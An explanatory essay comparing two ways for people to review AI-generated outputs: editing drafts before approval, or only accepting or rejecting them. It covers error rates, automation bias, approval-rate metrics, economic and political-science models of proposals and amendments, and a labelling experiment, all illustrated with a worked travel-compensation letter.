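# Editing AI Outputs Before Approval Compared with Accept-or-Reject Review

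## What reviewers can do with an AI output, and how the results are counted

Companies that use AI to write letters, label data or operate software often have a person check each output before it takes effect. The interface determines what this reviewer can do. In *binary review*, the reviewer can only accept or reject the whole output. In *edit-and-approve review*, the reviewer can also change the output and approve the changed version. The difference affects how many errors remain after review, how much work the review takes, and what developers can later learn from it.

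Suppose an AI system drafts a letter for a travel company, offering a customer compensation for a cancelled trip. The draft gives the customer until 14 March to reply, but the real deadline is 24 March. It offers £300 instead of the £100 set by the company's guidelines. It also leaves out the condition that the company pays only after it receives the original receipt. The rest of the letter is correct, and an employee now has to decide what to do with it.

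### From two buttons to an open text box

With only accept and reject buttons, the employee can either send the letter, including any errors, or stop it. The company learns from a bare rejection that something was wrong with the draft, but not what. Some interfaces therefore let the reviewer add a reason, and some require the reviewer to make the correction. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared a bare verdict with a required correction in an experiment with 2,784 participants. The participants checked pre-annotations (labels that a machine proposes for a person to check or correct), which were greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. One randomly chosen group only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other group also had to type in the right value for any figure it marked as incorrect, so rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it.

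Free editing removes the need to reject a draft that is mostly right. The employee changes one digit in the date and one in the amount, types in the condition and sends the result. Front, a company that makes software for handling customer messages, has offered AI drafts on these terms. According to Front's *Accelerate responses with suggested replies*, an employee can send the draft as it stands, edit it first, or delete it. (Front closed the feature to new customers on 6 October 2026.)

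A reviewer may also send the job back to the model. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes a tool for animating sketches that lets users accept the AI's proposal, edit it by hand, or ask the AI to revise it. The study's eight participants edited by hand when the fault was small and local, partly because a new attempt might spoil what was already right. They asked for a revision when the fault was easier to describe than to fix, such as a movement in the wrong direction. By that logic, the employee would correct a wrong date by hand but ask for a new draft if the whole letter had the wrong tone.

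Real systems mix these options. LangChain makes software for building AI agents, and its documentation describes a review step that pauses an agent before it acts. Developers choose which decisions the reviewer can make for each kind of action. In the documentation's example, the reviewer can only approve or reject a database command, but can also edit a file before the agent writes it. Accepting or rejecting items one by one falls between binary review and editing. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students ticked which of eight AI suggestions they wanted, and the model then rewrote their draft accordingly. Students could not reword the suggestions at that step, and they ended up with a new machine-written text to check.

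European law does not settle whether reviewers should be able to edit AI outputs or only accept or reject them. Under the EU AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A reject button lets them disregard it. They might override it by editing it or by writing something else, and the article requires neither method.

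### What happens after a rejection

A rejection leaves the customer without a letter, and any comparison with editing depends on who then supplies one.

After a rejection, a person may write a new output from scratch, or the model may try again. At Front, an employee who discards a draft writes a reply without it. Binary review then takes as long as reading one letter and writing another, and the new letter may contain the employee's mistakes instead of the model's. In LangChain's scheme, a rejected action does not run, and the reviewer's message goes back to the model, which can propose something else. A second draft of the letter might correct the amount but introduce a wrong date, so the employee has to read all of it again, and a fair measurement has to include every round.

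An output marked as wrong may also be left uncorrected. When Beck and colleagues asked only for a verdict, nobody supplied the right value for a figure marked as incorrect. That is reasonable for an experiment on spotting errors, but it would be a poor end point for a travel company that owes its customer an answer. Studies that stop at the verdict test whether reviewers can detect errors, not whether they can correct them. Even where Beck and colleagues required a correction, their accuracy measure credits an annotator for marking a wrong figure as wrong, whatever value the annotator then typed in.

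The usual argument for editing depends on the same point. Trinh and colleagues argue that a proposal is seldom wholly right or wholly useless, so a reviewer who can only accept or discard it throws away good work. The loss is large if a person then has to write the letter from scratch, but small if the model produces a better draft in a few seconds.

### Errors that reviewers leave and errors that they add

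*Undercorrection* means leaving a wrong output, or a wrong part of one, as it was. *Overcorrection* means rejecting or changing something that was right. Beck and colleagues express both as rates:

undercorrection = wrong items marked as correct / all wrong items

overcorrection = right items marked as incorrect / all right items

Each rate needs its own denominator. A reviewer who accepts everything has an overcorrection rate of 0% and an undercorrection rate of 100%, and these figures are reversed for a reviewer who rejects everything.

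In that experiment, each item was a single figure. A letter has many parts, so the result depends on whether one counts letters or parts. Suppose a letter has ten points that a careful employee could check, including a condition that should be there but is missing. Three points are wrong, namely the date, the amount and the missing condition. The employee corrects the date, overlooks the other two errors, and changes a correct booking reference to a wrong one. Undercorrection is two out of three, and overcorrection is one out of seven. The letter goes out with three *residual errors*, meaning errors present in the output after approval. Two are original errors, and the employee introduced the third.

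If the same employee could only accept or reject the letter, they would reject it after noticing the wrong date, which would also stop the wrong amount and the missing condition they hadn't noticed. Binary review can therefore stop unnoticed errors when the reviewer notices another error in the same output. Editing lacks this protection because the reviewer fixes what they noticed and approves the rest. However, rejection protects against unnoticed errors only if the replacement is really new. An employee who copies most of the rejected draft into the replacement also copies the incorrect £300.

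*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when checking it oneself would have shown it to be wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the employee sends the £300 offer although the guidelines are open in the next window. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the drafting software normally lists every condition, an employee may not think to look for one it has left out.

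A wrong amount in the final letter does not prove automation bias, since the employee might have misread the guidelines even without a draft. Researchers also need to measure how often people make errors unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines with correct computer support, incorrect support, or none. Compared with no support, correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Automation bias accounts for only that increase, because participants would have made some errors without the software.

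*Anchoring* is the pull of a starting value or draft on the final judgement or text. An employee who would have offered £100 without a draft reads an AI-drafted letter offering £300, thinks the figure is too high, and changes it to £200. The letter is still wrong, even though the employee checked the draft and disagreed with it. This can easily happen in an editing interface, which allows partial corrections. Binary review does not eliminate anchoring, because a person who rejects a draft and writes a new letter has already read the old figure.

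### Two ways of hiding errors

People who worry that editing "hides errors" may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

An edited output may still contain errors while its readers assume a person has checked it. In the IAPP article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one speaker complains that many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks over its work. That opinion is plausible and has some indirect experimental support. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that UK adults rated an article as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated than when it had no label. A letter with an employee's name at the bottom resembles the unlabelled article, but the study did not test a label such as "checked by a person", so it cannot show how much extra trust a human check adds.

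The option to edit may also make reviewers less strict about what they initially accept. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), many people who wrote with AI suggestions saw them as template text to modify as needed, and this appeared to lower their threshold for accepting. If they don't make those changes later, the suggestion reaches the reader unedited. These participants were writing their own texts, though, and an employee responsible for a company's letters may be more careful.

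The other complaint is that the monthly report counts a draft as approved even when a reviewer had to correct an error before the letter went to the customer. If employees approve 70 of 100 drafts unchanged, edit and approve 25, and reject 5, the approval rate is (70 + 25) / 100, or 95%, even though they changed or rejected 30 of the drafts.

Companies do count this way. Front's *Suggested replies sent* includes every AI draft that an employee sends, no matter how much the employee edited it. Front's *Suggested replies sent (%)* divides that number by all the drafts the AI suggested, which gives 95% in the example. The five rejected drafts may be even harder to study, because Front's *AI replies hub*, a list where managers can look through AI messages, keeps edited drafts but does not yet show discarded ones. Microsoft's *Use Copilot analytics report* is looser still, counting a response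 from the company's customer-service assistant as used when someone copies text from it, regardless of what that person then does with the text.

Manufacturers have long faced the same problem. The trade magazine Assembly defines first-pass yield as the number of usable parts that needed no rework, divided by the number of parts built. By that measure, the drafting system scores 70%. The quality management website iSixSigma uses the term "hidden factory" for the work of repairing or scrapping defective products. This work goes unseen when repaired units count towards total output.

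So the two interfaces can produce different approval rates even when the drafts and the reviewers' opinions of them are the same. If the employees in the example had only two buttons and rejected every draft they would otherwise have edited, approval would fall from 95% to 70%. If they accepted the drafts with only minor faults, approval would be between those two figures. When a company adds an edit button and approval rises, the increase is not evidence that its model has improved.

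### Why the common rates do not measure correctness

Reporting the 70, the 25 and the 5 separately keeps the repairs visible, but it does not show how many letters are right. If an auditor checks the 95 letters that went out and finds errors in 6 of the unchanged ones and 4 of the edited ones, about one letter in ten is wrong. Another office could report the same three numbers and have sent no wrong letters.

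People approve AI outputs for many reasons, and an approval doesn't record which one applied. In the study by Trinh and colleagues, participants accepted 27 of 32 AI proposals immediately, and some said in interviews that they tolerated small deviations when they expected little benefit from further correction. That may be sensible for an animated sketch, but an approval rate would count it the same as careless approval of a compensation letter.

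The edit rate is also a poor measure of errors, because people edit text that is correct. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies, researchers sorted participants' edits by hand and found 25 cases of removed text, 11 of added information, 8 of changed details, 6 of shortening, 5 of added salutations and 5 of added closing statements. The changed details and some of the removals may have corrected factual errors, but a missing salutation or closing statement is not a factual error. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants could adopt, edit or dismiss AI comments on students' work. They generally found the comments accurate but still added hints of their own. A low edit rate is ambiguous too, since it may come from good drafts or from reviewers who have stopped reading.

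*Edit distance* counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It measures how much the reviewer changed, regardless of what the change was about. Turning 14 March into 24 March takes one substitution, and so does turning £300 into £100. Adding "Payment depends on our receiving the original receipt." takes about 55 insertions. Making the opening paragraph warmer might take 200 edits and correct no errors. Front's *Suggested replies sent with minor edits* counts replies that remain more than 70% similar to the draft, measured by character changes. In a letter of 1,000 characters, correcting the date and the amount and adding the receipt sentence would together count as minor edits.

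Measures that compare meaning instead of characters also miss some changes. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of AI text completion, examined several similarity scores that researchers use as stand-ins for human acceptance and found that semantic similarity misses changes to key entities. Such a score could miss a changed date or sum of money, for example.

### Four outcomes to compare

To compare accept-or-reject review fairly with edit-and-approve review, researchers must first count the errors in the final outputs, checking them against an answer that does not come from the reviewer. The count should include errors the reviewer added, and it should cover both approved drafts and the replacements for rejected ones.

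Effort means all the reading, editing, waiting for new drafts and writing from scratch that it takes to get a usable output. In a small study by Trinh and colleagues, participants spent a median of 36.7 seconds on motion paths they accepted at once and 92.7 seconds on those they repaired or regenerated. Timing only up to the first click would have missed most of that difference.

Reliance on the AI covers how reviewers respond to correct outputs and, separately, how they respond to wrong ones. The company wants reviewers to follow correct drafts, so agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, which shows only when a reviewer follows a wrong draft and could have known it was wrong.

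The last outcome is usable feedback, meaning information from the review that can help improve the model. In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) treat an edit as both a sign of failure and a validated answer that developers can train on, whereas a bare rejection gives only the sign of failure. However, an edited answer may still contain errors that the reviewer missed. At Front, every suggested reply that an employee sends, edited or not, joins a pool of past conversations that the AI draws on for similar questions. If the employee corrects the date but misses the £300, the wrong sum goes into the pool too.

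## What formal models of review predict

If reviewers always choose the option with the best result, letting them edit can't do worse than accept-or-reject review. They can still accept or reject the draft as it is, so they can leave the editing option unused when it wouldn't help.

Economists have worked out when this argument holds. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies a principal (here, the company) who leaves a decision to an agent (the employee). The principal does best to leave every option open if both want the same outcome and nothing can change what the agent knows. In review, though, the employee's knowledge does change, because the employee learns what is wrong with a draft by reading it. Reading takes effort, and the options on the screen can affect how much effort seems worthwhile.

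### Why a sensible reviewer may not look closely

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the task alone. In the model, solving takes effort, so the person accepts unless their own answer would be better by enough to justify the effort. Suppose an employee writing alone gets 95 letters in 100 right, the AI gets 85 right, and avoiding a wrong letter is worth 100 minutes of work. The employee's higher accuracy is then worth an average of 10 minutes per letter. If writing a letter takes 20 minutes, the employee does better to accept the draft, even though they know they are more accurate than the AI.

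That is binary review with a human rewrite. If the employee could find and fix the faults in 5 minutes, the same gain would be worth the effort. So the burden of effort can be a reason to offer editing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) cites earlier research in which people used a strategy more when a decision aid made it easier.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives how long a person should check. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

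1 − e^(−V/κ)

An error that the person finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that they miss costs c minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate, so reducing the AI's error rate to a tenth shortens checking by about 11.5 minutes. The share of drafts that go out wrong stays at about 0.85%, because the person checks less as the AI improves.

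Lijo doesn't compare interfaces, but the repair cost R depends on the interface. If an error in a letter would take 70 minutes to sort out later and the employee can repair it in 1 minute by editing, checking is worthwhile once about 7% of drafts are wrong. If repair means an hour of rewriting, checking is worthwhile only when more than half are wrong, because catching an error saves just 10 minutes. If an error would take 600 minutes to sort out later, the two thresholds are 0.83% and 0.93%, so the repair cost matters mainly when errors take little time to sort out later. Beck and colleagues found that requiring a correction changes how often people flag figures.

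These predictions assume that the person knows how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's model, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when it was misled in this way and in none when it was given the true rate. This result is only weak evidence about people. The model also allows at most one error per draft, so it doesn't cover cases where rejecting a draft for one error also removes others.

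Szalay shows how an extra option can make people investigate less. In his example, the right action is low, middle or high, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Missing it by one step means a loss of 4, and missing it by two means a loss of 16. An agent who doesn't investigate picks the middle and loses 3 on average. Investigating reduces the loss to 0, so it is worth 3 to the agent. If the principal bans the middle action, an agent who doesn't investigate loses 7 on average. An agent who investigates loses 1 on average, because the middle is right a quarter of the time and the agent can't choose it. Investigating is then worth 6 to the agent.

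Suppose an employee reviewing a compensation letter suspects that the £300 it offers is too much, but hasn't opened the guidelines. They can edit the amount to a middle option such as £200 and send the letter. Without an edit box, they have to accept £300 or stop the letter, which gives them more reason to look up the right amount.

The ban does harm when a middle option is the right one. In Szalay's example, the principal suffers the same losses as the agent, and the two together gain from the ban only if investigating costs between 3 and 4. Below 3, the agent investigates anyway, and above 4, the investigation costs more than it is worth. The case for removing the edit button is even weaker when the employee loses nothing by rejecting, because rejecting is then the easy way to avoid looking anything up.

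The other condition, that reviewer and company want the same outcome, can also fail. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models people who mind a mistake more when they made it by going against a recommendation. They follow the recommendation too often, which leaves their own knowledge unused. An employee may leave the £300 unchanged because a wrong change would be their own fault, while an error in the draft would be the software's. In the model, this extra fear has no effect on someone who is certain of the answer, so it matters most for errors that the reviewer suspects but is unsure about.

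Checking can also take too much effort for any interface to help. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers of scientific papers who can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it. When verifying takes more than a certain amount of effort, it is never the best choice, and readers decide between ignoring and trusting. Being able to edit an AI output is likewise of little use to a reviewer when finding out what needs editing takes too much effort.

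However, AI help doesn't always reduce effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models people who choose how much attention to give a decision. According to *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026), the model shows that AI input improves accuracy but can also raise error rates and make people think harder.

### A simple model of noticed and missed errors

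The following illustrative model does not come from a published study, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Every draft letter contains three errors, and the reviewer notices each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A reviewer who can edit the draft corrects the errors they notice, adds none, and approves the letter.

Editing leaves an average of 1.5 errors per letter (3 × 0.5). Out of every eight drafts, the reviewer on average notices no errors in one and sends it unedited, corrects all three errors in another, and corrects only some of the errors in the other six. Six of the seven edited letters therefore still contain an error, so an edit is poor evidence that a letter is now correct.

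With only two buttons, the same reviewer rejects any draft in which they notice an error. One draft in eight gets through with all three errors, which comes to 0.375 errors per letter across all eight. A person rewrites the other seven. If a rewritten letter has r errors on average, binary review leaves

0.375 + 0.875r

errors per letter. Editing wins only if this is more than 1.5, which requires r to be above about 1.29. That is also the average number of errors left in an edited draft. Both interfaces let the same one draft in eight through, so the comparison comes down to a partly corrected draft against a rewritten one. A competent employee starting from a blank page might well make fewer than 1.29 errors, though they would have to write seven letters out of eight. An employee who is still anchored on the draft's wording might not do so well.

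A company would soon abandon a system that made three errors in every draft, so suppose instead that half of its drafts are clean and the other half have three errors each. The system replaces each rejected draft with a new one, which the employee also reviews. Out of 16 drafts, an employee using accept-or-reject review approves the 8 clean ones and 1 of the others, after missing all three of its errors. The 9 approved letters contain 3 errors, or 0.33 per letter. With editing, all 16 drafts go out with 12 of their original 24 errors, or 0.75 per letter. Accept-or-reject review leaves fewer errors per letter, but the employee has to read an average of 1.78 drafts for each letter approved.

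If each flawed draft instead has only one error, binary review passes the 8 clean drafts and 4 of the flawed ones, so the 12 approved letters contain 4 errors, again 0.33 per letter. With editing, 16 letters go out with 4 errors, a lower rate of 0.25 per letter.

A reviewer has three chances to reject a draft with three errors, but only one chance if the draft has a single error. In the single-error case, there are also no unnoticed errors for rejection to stop. Editing is certain to remove an error the reviewer notices, while rejection replaces the draft with a new one that may have its own error. In this model, editing therefore does better whenever flawed drafts have exactly one error, regardless of how many drafts are flawed or how often the reviewer notices the error.

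The gap is wider for a company that counts letters with errors instead of total errors. With three errors per flawed draft, 1 in 9 approved letters contains an error under binary review, compared with 7 in 16 with editing. With one error per flawed draft, the share is 1 in 3 under binary review and 1 in 4 with editing.

These numbers don't refute the argument that an extra option can't hurt, because the editing reviewer isn't using their options well. They fix one error and approve the letter, although every draft with errors in this model has three. A better reviewer would edit when they had found all three errors and reject when they had found only one or two. Out of 16 drafts, they would approve 10, with 3 errors in total. That is 0.30 errors and 1.6 drafts read per approved letter, both better than under binary review. Real reviewers seldom know how many errors a draft contains, but they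 can learn to treat one error as a sign of others.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the results vary. Half of all drafts are clean in every row, and "editing" means that the reviewer corrects any errors they notice and then approves the draft.

| Assumption about flawed drafts | Errors per approved letter, binary review | Errors per approved letter, editing | Drafts read per approved letter, binary review |
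|---|---|---|---|
| Three errors | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.78 |
| Two errors | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| One error | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Three errors; the reviewer notices all or none | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Three errors; the reviewer rejects only after noticing two | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Three errors; new drafts repeat the old errors | 1.50 | 0.75 | 4.50 |

In the fourth row, the reviewer no longer notices each error independently. If they either read carefully and see every error or skim and see none, they are no more likely to notice a problem when there are three errors than when there is one, so binary review loses its advantage. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, since a tired employee is likely to miss both the date and the amount.

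In the fifth row, the reviewer accepts a letter with one error because waiting for another draft is a nuisance. Accept-or-reject review doesn't let the reviewer correct the error directly, so someone who would gladly have changed one digit may decide that the letter is good enough.

The last row covers errors that the model repeats. Suppose that half of all requests always produce the same three errors, perhaps because the drafting system has an old copy of the guidelines. Asking for another draft helps only if the model sometimes produces a good one, and for these requests it never does. The employee keeps rejecting drafts until they miss all three errors in one. In practice they would give up sooner and write the letter themselves.

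Mistaken edits hurt editing more than mistaken rejections hurt accept-or-reject review. When each flawed draft contains one error, editing leads by 0.25 to 0.33. That lead disappears if the editor also introduces an error into correct text in more than 1 draft in 12, or if more than a third of their corrections are wrong. An accept-or-reject reviewer who raises false alarms equally often on clean and flawed drafts has to read more drafts, but the letters they approve are no worse.

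Attention may also differ between the interfaces. With three errors per flawed draft, an editor would have to notice about 78% of errors to match a binary reviewer who notices 50%. With one error per flawed draft, the editor would need to notice only a third. Experiments are needed to measure how large these differences are in practice, because editing could either increase or reduce reviewers' effort. Reviewers have more reason to look for errors they can easily fix, but less reason to look up the right answer if they can easily settle on a compromise.

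Part of binary review's advantage in the first row comes from extra reading. Suppose the editor also rereads each corrected letter until they find no new errors. If each reading gives a fresh 50% chance of noticing each remaining error, the editor leaves 0.42 errors per letter after 1.72 readings. Binary review leaves 0.33 after 1.78, so the gap becomes small. But assuming a fresh chance each time overstates how many errors the editor would catch, since someone who missed the wrong amount because they didn't know the guidelines will miss it again.

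The extra reading also reduces the number of letters an employee can send. Someone who can read 100 drafts a day approves only about 56 letters under binary review. If corrections took no time, an editor could send all 100. An editor makes an average of 0.75 corrections per letter in this case, so editing is faster unless a correction takes at least slightly longer than reading a whole draft.

In *Queue & AI* (2026), every minute of checking delays the tasks waiting behind it. The model predicts that reviewers become more selective about what they check when attention is scarce, and check more drafts when errors do more harm. A backlog could therefore undo the benefit of rejecting drafts. If time pressure cut an accept-or-reject reviewer's chance of noticing each error from 50% to 30%, the reviewer would leave 0.77 errors per letter, slightly more than an unhurried editor would.

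### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

The drafts so far have contained accidental errors, but political scientists have studied what happens when the proposer wants something different from the person deciding. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal note that in Oregon this level depended on what the school district had spent in 1916.

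Romer and Rosenthal's official wants the largest budget that will pass, but the logic is easier to see with positions on a line. Suppose the status quo is at 0, the reviewer's ideal is at 4 and the proposer's ideal is at 10. If the reviewer dislikes a position above 4 as much as one equally far below it, they are indifferent between 8 and 0. The proposer can therefore offer 8 and get it, assuming the reviewer accepts when indifferent. If the reviewer can amend the proposal, they change it to 4.

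How much the proposer can gain depends on the fall-back. The proposer can get at most 6 if the status quo is 2, but gets the full 10 if it is −2. A reviewer with a terrible alternative will accept nearly anything, which is why Romer and Rosenthal find that voters can be better off when the official may impose some tax without asking them. The fall-back is then no longer zero spending, so the threat behind the proposal is weaker.

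The same reasoning applies to what happens after a letter is rejected. If rejection means that the customer gets no reply, or that the employee loses an hour writing one, the employee has reason to accept a poor draft. A company that removes the edit button can limit the damage by providing a quick and reliable way to replace a rejected letter.

### A reason to forbid amendments

Legislatures sometimes give up the power to amend bills, which is odd if that power protects the person deciding. In the late nineteenth century, the US House of Representatives increasingly used procedures that stopped members from amending its committees' bills, although members could have refused to adopt those procedures. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that the House may have gained from this restriction because it gave committees more reason to study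 the subjects of their bills.

In one model, the outcome is the policy plus an amount between 0 and 1 that nobody knows at first. The committee can spend resources to learn that amount, and the House sees whether the committee has done so but not what it found. The House wants an outcome of 0, and the committee wants something a little higher.

If the House can amend the bill freely and the committee reveals everything it knows, the House will use that information to get the outcome the House prefers. The committee therefore has a reason to distort what it reveals, so the House trusts the committee less, and much of the information never affects the policy. A committee that foresees this may not investigate. If the House can only accept the bill or keep the status quo, the committee can get more of what it wants, so it has more reason to investigate.

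If the committee's ideal is 0.1 and losses are squared distances from each side's ideal, Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas imply that the committee investigates at any cost up to 0.088 when the House can't amend its bill, but only at costs below about 0.053 when the House can amend freely. At a cost of 0.07, it therefore investigates only if the House gives up amendments. The House's expected loss is then about 0.015, compared with 0.083 if nobody investigates. Even when the cost is low enough that the committee would investigate under either rule, the House loses less without amendments, 0.015 against 0.031.

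The benefit of barring amendments disappears as the committee's and the House's preferences diverge. By the same formulas, the House is never worse off barring amendments when the committee's ideal point is less than about 0.16 from its own, and never worse off allowing them when the distance is above about 0.20. In between, the House gains from a ban only if the committee would not investigate without one. A ban also doesn't help if investigating takes too much effort under either rule.

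### Where an AI drafter differs from a political proposer

In Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it model, the proposer knows what the voters want and picks the most favourable offer that they will still accept. A drafting system that writes £300 because it misread the guidelines isn't choosing its offer this way. Its errors may be too high or too low, and their size doesn't depend on how far the employee will compromise. The model fits better if the system is consistently biased in one direction. For example, a company that sells both the drafting software and the travel vouchers it recommends might tune the drafts to offer as many vouchers as reviewers will accept.

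Romer and Rosenthal also allow only one vote, so the voters can't hold out for a better proposal. An employee who can ask for another draft can hold out, but has to read more. Repeated proposals don't always help the people deciding. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), a proposer who can make a series of proposals gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting point. But that result applies to groups of voters with conflicting interests, and each round starts from whatever the last vote adopted. A single employee can refuse every draft that is worse than the fall-back.

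Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument is even harder to apply to AI drafts. Their committee decides whether to spend its own resources on investigating, and it knows in advance whether the House can amend its bill. Banning edits doesn't by itself make a drafting model follow the guidelines more carefully, so any improvement in the drafts would have to come from the people who build the system. A software supplier that earns nothing from rejected drafts might spend more on checking them than one whose customers quietly fix every draft, but only if it expects the ban to last and can tell which drafts customers rejected.

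The two theories also differ in whose choices they restrict. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model restricts the person who decides, so that the proposer will investigate. Szalay's model restricts the person who has to investigate, who is more like an employee checking a letter. His result depends on the company committing to the restriction. An employee who expects a manager to fix any rejected letter by hand can reject it without finding out what is wrong.

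## Experiments that change what the reviewer may do

Experiments can show how carefully people check an AI output when they know they will have to fix it, which formal models can't. To do so, an experiment has to randomly assign reviewers different options for the same outputs. Beck and colleagues did this with their greenhouse-gas figures by requiring one group to supply the right value for any figure it rejected.

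### Making reviewers supply the right answer

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong. They varied two other conditions at random. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions last, and half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The three conditions had two settings each, which made eight groups (a 2×2×2 design).

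Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, because the first three differed between groups. Three of the seven were right and four were wrong. Besides undercorrection and overcorrection, Beck and colleagues report

accuracy = (right items marked as correct + wrong items marked as incorrect) / all items

With three right figures and four wrong ones, this equals

1 − (4 × undercorrection + 3 × overcorrection) / 7

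Someone who accepted every figure would score 43%, and someone who rejected every figure would score 57%. Participants averaged 68% when they had to supply corrections and 66% when they didn't, so neither group did much better than someone who rejected everything.

These averages are compatible with the warning in the paper's abstract that the requirement "increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". Participants who had to supply corrections marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and the drop in false alarms had the larger effect on accuracy. For example, if undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points and overcorrection fell by 9, accuracy would rise by (3 × 9 − 4 × 3) / 7, or about 2 points.

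Accuracy gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, though they are seldom equally bad. A travel company loses a few minutes when an employee wrongly flags a correct letter, but £200 when the employee lets the mistaken £300 offer through. With the changes in the example, the requirement would do more harm than good if a missed error were more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. The effect on accuracy also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, the same changes would raise accuracy by 8.4 points, even though reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors.

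The two-point difference is also fragile, because it is statistically significant in the raw comparison (p = 0.028) but disappears in a regression that adjusts for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. In the regression, the requirement still reduces the number of figures marked as incorrect and the rate of overcorrection. Adjusting for time is questionable because having to type in corrections may itself change how long people take, so the raw comparison is safer. Neither analysis shows that the requirement made people less accurate overall.

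Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in flagged figures to people avoiding extra work. Alternatively, having to enter a value may have sent some participants back to the table, where they found no better figure and changed their minds about flagging. That would explain part of the fall in false alarms and count in favour of editing. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Errors that reviewers don't recognise

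The kind of error made far more difference than the requirement did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as one digit replacing another, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts, although a summary of the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Recognizing one figure as correct required knowing that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

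An employee checking a compensation letter can compare the deadline with the one on file, much as participants compared a figure with the table. The missing condition about the original receipt is more like an error that reviewers can catch only if they know the rules. Someone who doesn't know that the company needs the receipt will neither reject the letter nor add the condition, so being allowed to edit makes no difference to that error.

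Beck and colleagues took their predictions from survey research, where one person may check how another has coded people's answers. In *dependent verification*, the checker can see the existing code. Lyberg and colleagues studied this practice and set out four principles that explain why checkers let wrong codes stand. People try to save mental effort. They use rules of thumb instead of judging each case individually. Liking or trusting the source of a suggestion can override their reasoning. They also expect a system to be logical, so when a suggestion is a random mistake, they assume there is a reason for it.

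The drop in flagged figures fits the first principle. To test the second, Beck and colleagues checked whether participants judged the AI by its first three figures, and found no sign that they did. The third principle has better support. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. But only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken that survey, and researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also differ in other ways. The experiment didn't test the fourth principle. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because participants were already trying hard and many errors were too hard for them to catch.

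### Compulsory correction and optional editing

One group in this experiment could accept or reject a figure, and the other could accept or replace it, but edit-and-approve review allows all three. When editing is optional, an employee who suspects that £300 is too much but doesn't know the right amount can still reject the letter. Participants who had to supply corrections couldn't flag a figure without entering another one. Optional editing might avoid the extra missed errors, but the experiment didn't test this. It also can't show whether editing leaves fewer errors in the final output, because its accuracy measure doesn't take into account the values people typed in.

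The result may even count against binary review in some workplaces. Participants who only gave verdicts could reject a figure with one click and no consequences, whereas an employee who rejects a letter may have to write a new one. If people report fewer errors when reporting them means more work, binary review could lead to fewer reports wherever rejecting an output takes more work than editing it.

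Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags, so that nobody can save themselves work by accepting a figure. This is easy to arrange for a single figure, but with a long letter the second person would have to find the error again, and might miss it, unless the first left a note.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

Being able to edit can also affect whether people use a machine's output at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied why people avoid a forecasting model once they know it makes mistakes, even when their own forecasts are worse. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of American high school students to estimate the student's percentile on a maths test. More accurate estimates earned them more money. They could get help from a statistical model that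 used the same facts, and they knew its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

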